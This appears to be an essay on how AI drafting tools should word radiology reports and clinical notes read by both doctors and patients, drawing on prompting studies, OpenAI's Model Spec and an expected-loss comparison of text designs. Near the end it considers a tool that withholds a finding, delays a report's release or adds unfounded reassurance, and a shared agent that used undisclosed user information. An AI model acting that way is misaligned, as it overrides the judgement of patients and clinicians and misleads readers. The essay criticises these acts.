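When the smallest model received a note, 45.5% of its Javanese outputs were unusable, mostly because they were in the wrong language, compared with 7.0% without a note. Further training on a larger model's translations cut the unusable outputs to 4.0%. A hospital that uses a small model should therefore check that a longer instruction does not make its reports worse.

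Merx and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends") rather than from giving instructions about style ("use an informal tone"). A description probably helps more because the model can use it to make choices the prompt's writer did not think of. For a scan report, "the patient will read this alone this evening" might work better than "use simple language", though nobody has tested this on reports.

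The benefit for reports could also be smaller than the averages. For the 27-billion-parameter model, notes raised scores by 16.5 points for conversations but only 2.5 points for how-to texts, and they made almost no difference for news. Merx and colleagues think notes help formal texts less because models write formally by default. Radiology reports are also formal, but patients need help with the vocabulary more than the tone, and the translation scores mainly reflect tone.

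### Clinicians, data scientists and patients

A test of medical explanations is closer to the problem of scan reports. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had models explain a computer's predictions of diabetes or stroke to clinicians, data scientists and patients. Each explanation had to use the same evidence, which was the prediction and a list of how far each factor, such as age or body mass index, had raised or lowered it.

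The simplest method added a description of the reader's role to the prompt. A more elaborate system, XstrAI, planned what the reader needed, wrote the text, and checked that it matched the evidence and suited the reader. It could revise the text up to twice. In one case, the check caught a draft for a patient that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive prediction, although high blood pressure had made that prediction less likely.

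Musicco and colleagues compared the wording of the explanations with texts written for each audience, using MedlinePlus articles for patients. When the prompt gave only a role description, at most 4% of the stroke explanations for patients and 27% of the diabetes ones matched the patient texts best. With XstrAI, 79% and 99% did. For data scientists, though, AI judges preferred the explanations written from the role description alone. Perhaps a role description is enough for readers who want the technical prose that the model would write anyway, but not for lay readers.

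XstrAI's explanations for patients sounded like a patient leaflet but were still hard to read. Their average readability grade was 12, about twice what experts recommend for health information. They were also less exact than the texts from the simple prompt. They left out the patient's measured values by design and moved factors that she could change, such as her weight, up the list. An AI checker correctly identified the direction of a factor's effect in 70% of cases, compared with 99% for the simple prompt's texts.

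A patient could therefore conclude that her weight affected the prediction more than her age did. Her doctor's version keeps the factors close to their original order, so it would show that her age had the greater effect.

Only 15 people rated the explanations, five for each audience, and they saw no competing versions. The five laypeople gave the explanations 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.0 for trust, but nobody checked what they had learned.

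### Different facts for different readers

In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a text's content changes when a model adapts it. Four models adapted 12 news articles for five audiences, including young people who get their news from social media, people with intermediate skills in the language, and specialists. A researcher and a journalist had picked out 31 essential facts, two to four per article.

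The adapted versions kept 71% to 80% of these facts, depending on the model, though no omission changed an article's main idea. Half of the versions were written with an added instruction to change only the form and leave the facts, their certainty and the balance between positions alone. This addition raised the share of facts kept by three to nine percentage points.

To compare the facts in two versions, Yu and colleagues used the Jaccard distance:

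D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of essential facts in one version and B is the set in the other. |A ∩ B| is the number of essential facts in both versions, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one. The distance is 0 if the versions contain the same essential facts and 1 if they have none in common.

Suppose Salmi's report contains four essential facts: there is a lump, it was not there in January, it is at the front of the surgical cavity, and the radiologist suspects growth. The oncologist's version leaves out the fact about January, and Salmi's version leaves out the radiologist's suspicion. The versions share two facts and together cover all four, so the distance is 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If both had left out only the fact about January, the distance would be 0, although each would still contain three of the four facts.

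In the study, the average distance ranged from 0.21 to 0.29 across the four models. One German article was about turning vacant buildings into affordable housing. A model's version for young readers left out that safety requirements would still apply, but its version for people with intermediate German kept this.

The study clearly shows that adapted versions lose essential facts, but it is weaker evidence that naming a different audience changes which facts are lost. Each model wrote only one version per article, audience and instruction, so the study doesn't show how much two versions for the *same* audience would have differed. If the models had dropped facts at random, the average distances would have been roughly 0.33 to 0.45. The actual distances were lower, which means that the versions largely left out the same facts, perhaps because they all had to fit the same word limit.

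One broadcasting manager whom Yu and colleagues interviewed pointed out that journalists cannot read every version if there are a thousand of them.

### No test with two named readers

In all of these experiments, the AI system is told to write each text for one kind of reader. Panigrahi and August's prompt names five readers, but it requests a separate text for each. No published test appears to name two different readers for a single text and then check how well the text works for each.

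*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a collection of tasks for evaluating models in Russian, comes closest to addressing text for both experts and lay readers. It says that abstracts, reports and similar scientific texts are for "both specialists and the general public", but it treats them as one readership. Barone and colleagues had experts and patients rate the same answers, but they had asked the models only to simplify the language.

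The case for naming two readers in one instruction is therefore an inference from tests that named only one. The inference could be wrong, because a model might write at a level between the two, too plain for the oncologist and too technical for the patient. A simple experiment could test this by giving a model the same findings with three instructions: one naming no reader, one naming only the oncologist and one naming both. Oncologists and patients could then answer questions about the resulting reports.

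### What to put in the specification

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is how lay readers misread specialist text. Five questions cover the main problems.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for Salmi's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who will read the text first? | This reader has no explanation from anyone else yet | Salmi, probably soon after its release |
| Who else will read it? | Other readers may need details that the first does not | Her oncologist |
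| What does each reader know? | This determines which terms need plain words | Salmi knows her diagnosis and history. The oncologist knows the terms and can open the scan |
| What will each reader decide? | This determines which facts are essential | Salmi decides whether to call and what to ask. The oncologist decides on another scan, a biopsy or a change of treatment |
| Is help at hand? | This determines how much the text must explain by itself | Possibly not until the oncologist calls |

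A bare instruction for the report could be:

> Draft the report for this brain MRI from my findings.

A full instruction for the same report could be:

> Draft the report for this brain MRI from my findings. The patient will probably read it first, on the portal, and may have nobody to ask until her oncologist calls. She knows she has a grade 2 astrocytoma and we are watching for growth, but she has no medical training. She will decide whether to phone the clinic and what to ask. Her oncologist will read it too, look at the images, and decide whether to repeat the scan, take a biopsy or change the treatment. The oncologist needs the location, the appearance, the comparison with January and how strongly I suspect growth. Keep all my findings and my degree of certainty. If I have not made clear how likely growth is, ask me before you draft.

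The full instruction mostly describes people and their decisions, because descriptions helped more than style instructions in the translation test. The request to keep the findings and their certainty resembles one that modestly reduced omissions in the newsroom study, so the radiologist still has to check for omissions. The full instruction does not specify which reader comes first if the readers' needs conflict.

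Some professionals already write instructions like this. One editor described to Yu and colleagues how she uses AI to draft replies to audience complaints. For a complaint about an article on a Hungarian power station, she told the model that the article's author was an all-round correspondent and not necessarily an expert in reactor safety, and she listed what the reply should cover. She then checked the draft herself.

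Giving an AI system more detail about readers can cause problems. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested AI agents that several people share in a virtual environment. Access to the users' profiles helped the agents work out which person a conversation was about, but it also led them to use information that nobody had revealed in it. If a specification describes a patient as anxious or a poor reader, that description could end up in her report, where she and everyone else with access would see it. The specification should include what she knows about her tumour and leave out personal details that the tool does not need.

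### When to ask and when to assume

A system should ask about readers when the answer would change the text and the user probably knows it. For example, the lawyer who wants a memo on the weak points of a case can say in a few seconds whether the client will see it, which affects how much law the memo has to explain. One journalist in the newsroom study similarly preferred asking people what they want from the news to inferring it.

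A radiologist who reads dozens of scans a day would soon tire of being asked who will read each report, especially as the answer hardly ever changes. The hospital should put the answer in the tool's standing instructions. If it hasn't, a tool that drafts radiology reports in the United States should assume that the patient will read them. If that assumption is wrong, the oncologist has to read a few unnecessary words, which is less serious than the risk that a patient will misunderstand what the scan found from a report written only for doctors.

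An AI system shouldn't always assume a second reader. An engineer who asks why a line of code fails will probably be the only person to read the answer, so definitions for a manager would slow her down. A coding agent's final summary is more likely to reach a second reader, because people often forward summaries. If the agent works overnight, it has nobody to ask who will read the summary. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details themselves in such cases. The agent could reasonably assume that a manager will see the summary, and use words the manager can follow to list what it did not test.

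The system can also write down its guess about the readers, as the translation models did in their notes, and show it next to the draft. This takes less effort to answer than a question. A radiologist can read "I have assumed that the patient will see this" in a second and correct it if it is wrong. The note has to stay out of the report itself, or the patient will read it too.

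## Choosing what to write when readers' needs conflict

The full instruction for Salmi's report names two readers but does not rank them. This usually causes no trouble, because the wording that helps Salmi slows her oncologist by a few seconds at most. But a doctor may want a blunt list of everything that could be wrong with a patient, who will then read it alone. A hospital may want wording that keeps patients calm, even if it blurs what the oncologist needs to know. An AI system needs a way to decide what to write in such cases. OpenAI's published rules for its models mostly deal with the related question of whose instructions the model should follow.

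### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls these rules the Model Spec. It announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The rules include a chain of command, which ranks instructions by source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged, so the detailed description in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is still a good guide. The table applies the ranking to an imaginary tool that drafts radiology reports.

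| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example in the drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | Extra safeguards for users under 18 |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | Standing instructions from the vendor or hospital |
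| User | Whoever uses the application | The radiologist's requests |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | The usual tone |
| No authority | Quoted text, files and output from other software | Salmi's earlier reports and messages |

To resolve a conflict, the model collects every instruction that might apply. It drops any that go against the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, and any that a later message at the same level has replaced. Then it follows the rest. If the hospital limits the impression to two sentences and the radiologist asks for four, the model writes two because the hospital's instruction is higher-level.

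Salmi has no level of authority over the tool. Suppose the tool finds an old portal message in her chart asking for her reports in plain words. It should not treat that message as an instruction unless someone with authority, such as the hospital, has told it to act on such requests, which would take only one sentence.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This is reasonable for chatbots that people choose for themselves, but competition doesn't protect Salmi, who did not choose the drafting tool and cannot see its instructions. She is also unlikely to change hospitals during cancer treatment because of how the reports are worded.

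The chain of command determines whose instructions prevail, but not whose understanding counts. Even if the hospital and the radiologist agree about everything, the model may write "unremarkable" for a patient who takes the word as bad news. If the hospital instructs the model to make sure that patients understand their reports, Salmi's understanding counts for a great deal, although she has no more authority than before.

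### What the newest rules imply for an unaddressed reader

Honesty helps every reader to some extent, since a false statement about a tumour can mislead Salmi as well as her oncologist. But a true statement can also inform one reader and mislead another, as happens when findings are called "impressive". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That description covers what the model asserts, but doesn't obviously extend to what a reader with a different vocabulary will conclude.

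The rules on style help Salmi less. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. But a drafting tool can observe only the radiologist's and the hospital's preferences. A radiologist who writes tersely has in effect expressed a preference for terse reports, while Salmi has no chance to express hers.

The new wording on harm and care is more promising. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Salmi's scan report affects her, and anybody who knows how the portal works can foresee that she will read it. A model that follows these rules should therefore give some weight to whether she understands it. The rules leave it to the model's judgement how much weight to give this and what the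 oncologist may lose as a result.

It is a little unclear even who is meant to benefit. Newsroom America describes the value of human agency as strengthening *people's* ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade press article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new principle of helping *users* to understand and decide. Salmi doesn't use the drafting tool, so only the first summary clearly includes her.

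OpenAI's new guidance on context comes closest to her situation. Cornelißen explains that a model should weigh the benefit of using something it knows about a user against several risks, including that the wrong audience will see it. Information that suits a private reply may not suit an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it.

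So OpenAI does expect its models to consider people who will read a text they didn't request. But the concern in that example is that colleagues will learn something private, whereas Salmi may miss something she should know. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The pregnancy example seems to be one of these, since hardly anyone would defend revealing it. A company that builds drafting tools would get more use from an example in which the same words help one reader and mislead another.

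Any protection Salmi gets from these rules is also fairly weak. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of them are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. One rule requires the model to control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved this rule from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. If a patient's misreading counts as a side effect of drafting a report, a hospital or radiologist could tell the tool to disregard it.

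A model cannot make up for such an instruction by guessing what Salmi would want, because preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even a clear rule would not guarantee how a particular tool behaves.

### Three policies for a drafting tool

Since OpenAI leaves so much open, vendors and hospitals have to choose a policy. The simplest is to **write for the addressee and let the institution help other readers**. Salmi's health depends more on what her oncologist does with the report than on how she understands it, so the text that is best for the oncologist may also be best for Salmi. The hospital knows who can open the report, employs people who can phone her, can add a dictionary or a simplified version, and is accountable if something goes wrong. A tool that tried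 to write for everybody who might read a report would also have no obvious place to stop, since Salmi's might reach a second oncologist, an insurer, a relative and eventually a lawyer.

All of this depends on the institution making sure that lay readers' needs are met. A hospital and its vendor may each assume that the other has thought about patients. The patient then gets a report that nobody has adapted for her, and she may not get a phone call.

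A second policy is to **serve whoever is most easily harmed**. The main argument is that experts can recover from an unsuitable text more easily than lay readers can. An oncologist who finds a report too vague can open the images or ring the radiologist, while a patient reading it at nine in the evening can do neither. Ross and colleagues list the people who may be least equipped to interpret a result on its own, including those with limited English, low health literacy, cognitive impairment or high anxiety. Some of them rely on a carer to read it. These patients may also find it hardest to question a chatbot or press the clinic for an answer when the text fails them.

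But an expert's confusion can do more damage than a lay reader's, even when the lay reader is more easily confused. If softer wording leads the oncologist to miss a suspected recurrence, Salmi suffers. A writer who follows this policy consistently will therefore often keep the wording the expert needs. A careless writer may instead decide that frightened people are better off without bad news, and soften or omit it as some clinicians already do.

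The remaining policy is to **write for the addressee, but never in a way that will foreseeably mislead another reader**. It distinguishes misleading a reader from confusing one, because a misled reader has no reason to ask for an explanation. Preventing a false belief is usually easy, since the tool can replace "impressive" with "extensive" without losing anything the expert needs, and can explain "positive nodes" in a few words. The expert keeps control of the content, and the tool only has to consider reasonably foreseeable readers and misreadings.

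The word "foreseeably" is hard to apply because even the clearest phrase in the Minnesota survey had a 3% failure rate, and a ban on every phrase that anyone misreads would leave nothing to write. A workable threshold has to depend on both how many people misread a phrase and what they might do as a result. A phrase about cancer that one reader in five gets wrong surely needs attention, but the same failure rate may not matter for a remark about image quality.

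The requirement not to mislead lay readers is also only a minimum. A report written entirely in unexplained technical terms might meet it, because no lay reader would get far enough to form a false belief.

### A request for a frank differential diagnosis

Suppose a family doctor sees a patient whose neck gland has been swollen for six weeks. The doctor thinks the gland is reacting to an infection but has not ruled out lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and asks an AI tool for a frank list of possible diagnoses. If only the doctor will read the answer, it can be as blunt and abbreviated as the doctor likes. The doctor's and patient's needs conflict when the tool writes the answer into a visit note that the patient can also read.

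A tool that serves only the addressee might write:

> Reactive node most likely, r/o lymphoma.

In a medical note, "r/o lymphoma" stands for "rule out lymphoma". A doctor understands that lymphoma is still possible and that somebody has to exclude it, but a patient who looks up the abbreviation could easily conclude that the doctor has already ruled it out.

A tool designed to protect the most easily harmed reader might leave lymphoma off the list of possible diagnoses in a clinical note to spare the patient a night of worry. The next doctor to open the note would then see no sign that anyone had considered it, and the patient would be harmed by the late diagnosis. A tool that properly accounts for that harm will keep lymphoma on the list.

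Writing for the doctor without misleading the patient gives something like this:

> This is most likely a gland reacting to infection (reactive node). Lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is less likely but not yet ruled out.

This is 18 words longer and just as frank, since it keeps both diagnoses, their order and the fact that the question is open. It may well frighten the patient, but only about something her doctor really is considering. The policy forbids misleading her and gives no reason to shield her from an accurate statement.

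### A request for reassuring wording

Suppose a hospital puts "Use reassuring language in all reports" in the tool's standing instructions. This is a developer-level instruction, so a radiologist who dislikes it cannot cancel it with their own request.

Under the policy of serving the addressee, the tool would resist any reassurance that hid a suspicion from the oncologist. But if the hospital applied the instruction only to a separate version for patients, the oncologist would lose no information. The policy leaves the hospital to decide what patients are told, and the hospital has decided to comfort them, so the tool would have no grounds to object even if the reassurance was false. This seems to me the policy's decisive weakness.

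Prioritizing the most easily harmed reader gives no clear answer here, because the same wording can help one patient and harm another. A soothing report may help an anxious patient sleep, but it may reassure another so much that she doesn't follow up on an overdue appointment. The tool can't determine from the scan which patient will read the report.

A tool that must not mislead other readers can follow the instruction only in its tone. It can write in calm, complete sentences and include the clinic's phone number if the hospital supplies one, but it cannot write that a suspicious lump is probably nothing.

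This also fits OpenAI's rules, since a request about style doesn't permit the model to depart from the truth. A hospital could explicitly tell the tool to leave suspected cancers out of patients' versions. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec lists harmful instructions from users and developers as a risk, and this instruction could be one of them. But a model would have to judge whether leaving out a suspected cancer is harmful enough to justify refusing.

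For both requests, writing for the addressee within this limit produces the most defensible text. How much a tool should explain beyond the minimum still depends on how much the explanation burdens the expert and how likely a lay reader is to need it.

### Salmi's finding in three forms

A tool could present the finding in Salmi's report in technical language, in plain language, or as a *layered text*, which is one document with a plain part for lay readers and a technical part for experts. The technical form stays close to what the radiologist wrote:

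> Left parietal resection cavity, anterior aspect: enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity, new since January. Suspicious for tumor progression.

The plain form is nearly three times as long:

> Your scan shows a lump that was not there in January. It is on the left side of your brain, at the front of the area where you had surgery. The radiologist suspects that your tumor is growing, but the scan does not prove it.

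The layered form contains a shorter plain part and the whole technical finding:

> Since January, a new lump has appeared at the front of the area where you had surgery. The radiologist suspects that your tumor is growing, but the scan does not prove it. The technical finding is an enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity at the anterior aspect of the left parietal resection cavity, new since January and suspicious for tumor progression.

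The plain form leaves out the lobe of the brain, the uptake of contrast dye and the appearance on FLAIR. An oncologist who had only this version would need to open the scan to learn what kind of abnormality it was. The layered form keeps these details and adds two sentences, which she can skip once she knows the format. The plain part comes first so that Salmi can read it before encountering the word "hyperintensity".

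None of the three gives a probability, because the radiologist did not give one. "Probably growing" would sound more helpful than "suspects", but the tool would have no basis for it.

The drafts also contain no advice about biopsies or treatment and no promise of a call. The tool could add such a promise only if the clinic had made one.

### Comparing the designs by expected loss

The extra sentences are worth including when they lower the expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that a lay reader reads the text without help. Each design's expected loss is a fixed loss to the expert plus *p* times the loss to that lay reader. Figures without a cited source are invented and in arbitrary units.

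| Design | Expected loss | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.58 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical text | 1 + 10*p* | 2.0 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Plain text | 6 + 3*p* | 6.3 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Layered text | 2 + 4*p* | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The technical text works best for the expert and worst for a lay reader without help, and the reverse is true of the plain text. The layered text is slightly worse for each reader than the design that suits them best, because the expert has more to read and the lay reader may struggle with the technical part.

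Layering has a lower expected loss than the technical text when:

2 + 4*p* < 1 + 10*p*

1 < 6*p*

*p* > 1/6

With these figures, layering is worthwhile if more than about one text in six reaches a lay reader who has no help. The plain text is never better than the layered one, because *p* is a probability and would have to exceed 4.

The middle value of *p*, 0.58, comes from Richwine's finding that about 58% of adults with recent test results had seen a result before hearing from their clinician. This is a share of patients, not reports, and some of them had help from someone else, so it only roughly approximates *p*. But it is so far above 1/6 that a more accurate figure would probably lead to the same choice.

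The plain part of a layered text can contain mistakes. In the meta-analysis of simplified radiology reports, 0.9% had a clinically significant error. Suppose such an error means a loss of 100 units for an unaided lay reader. This adds 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 to her expected loss, and the layered text's expected loss becomes 2 + 4.9*p*. This is lower than the technical text's when *p* is above 1 ÷ 5.1, or about 0.2. At *p* = 0.58, the layered text's expected loss rises from 4.3 to 4.8, still well below the technical text's 6.8.

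At *p* = 0.58, the technical text becomes the better choice only if the error rate is much higher, with more than about 4.3% of the plain parts containing a serious error. The threshold for *p* is more sensitive to the assumption that help protects the reader. If a serious error harmed patients who had help as much as those who didn't, the layered text's loss would be 2.9 + 4*p*, and *p* would have to exceed about 0.32 for the layered text to be the better choice.

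The expert's loss is the most doubtful estimate, because nobody has measured what oncologists lose when a report includes a plain-language part. If the expert lost 4 units from the layered text instead of 2, the threshold without errors would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, and layering would be only slightly better at *p* = 0.58.

The calculation also gives a unit of loss to the patient the same weight as a unit of loss to the expert, which is a moral choice as much as a factual one. Let *w* be the weight of the patient's loss relative to the expert's. Somebody who serves only the addressee sets *w* to 0 and picks the technical text. Without errors, layering beats the technical text when *w* × *p* is greater than 1/6, which at *p* = 0.58 means when *w* is above about 0.29. A hospital would therefore still choose the layered text if it gave the patient's loss only 30% of the weight it gave the expert's.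 It would prefer the plain text only if it gave the patient's loss at least about seven times the weight of the expert's.

A rule against misleading other readers cannot be expressed as a weight in the calculation of readers' needs. The rule forbids writing "r/o lymphoma" in a note the patient can open, even if only one patient in ten will read the note alone. The calculation is useful for choosing among the texts the rule allows.

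For other kinds of AI writing, *p* may be much lower. If one in ten of a coding agent's answers reaches a manager who has nobody to ask, the expected loss is 2.0 for the technical text and 2.4 for the layered text, so the agent should write for the engineer. Final summaries probably reach such managers more often. If three in ten do, the losses are 4.0 for the technical text and 3.2 for the layered text, and a plain paragraph at the top is worth adding.

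### Decisions the system should not make alone

Some choices that could reduce a patient's distress are not a drafting tool's to make, such as withholding a finding. A tool that left the suspicion out of Salmi's version would be deciding for her that she was better off not knowing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what somebody really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is about users and future society, but the objection is at least as strong for Salmi, because she cannot tell the model that it has guessed wrong.

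A tool that controls the release of reports might also hold Salmi's back for a day so that her oncologist could call first. She has said that she would not want this, though Ross and colleagues also quote her as having learned from other patients that not everyone wants results at her pace. The tool cannot tell from a scan what a patient prefers. It could also put the hospital in breach of the information blocking rule by delaying a result, or of a state law by releasing one too early. The hospital should set the timing, letting the patient choose where the law allows it, and the tool should apply that setting.

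Cornelißen describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A reporting agent could handle exceptions similarly, filing results according to the hospital's settings and asking a person before holding anything back.

The tool should not add reassurance either. "Most lumps like this turn out to be harmless" is a medical claim that the radiologist has not made. Ross and colleagues trace the distress of reading results online to threat, uncertainty and a lack of control. Clearer wording can remove some of the uncertainty, but unfounded reassurance plays down the threat, which in Salmi's case is real. They write that a patient who reads that her tumour may be growing "should feel something", and they aim only to make sure she isn't left alone with it.

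A tool that isn't allowed to make these decisions can still raise them with somebody who is. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new rules say that models should flag disagreements with people's decisions. Before the radiologist signs Salmi's report, the tool could point out that Salmi may read it that night, that it doesn't indicate how likely growth is, and that nobody has recorded when her oncologist will call. The radiologist could then revise the sentence, phone the oncologist or sign the report as it stands.
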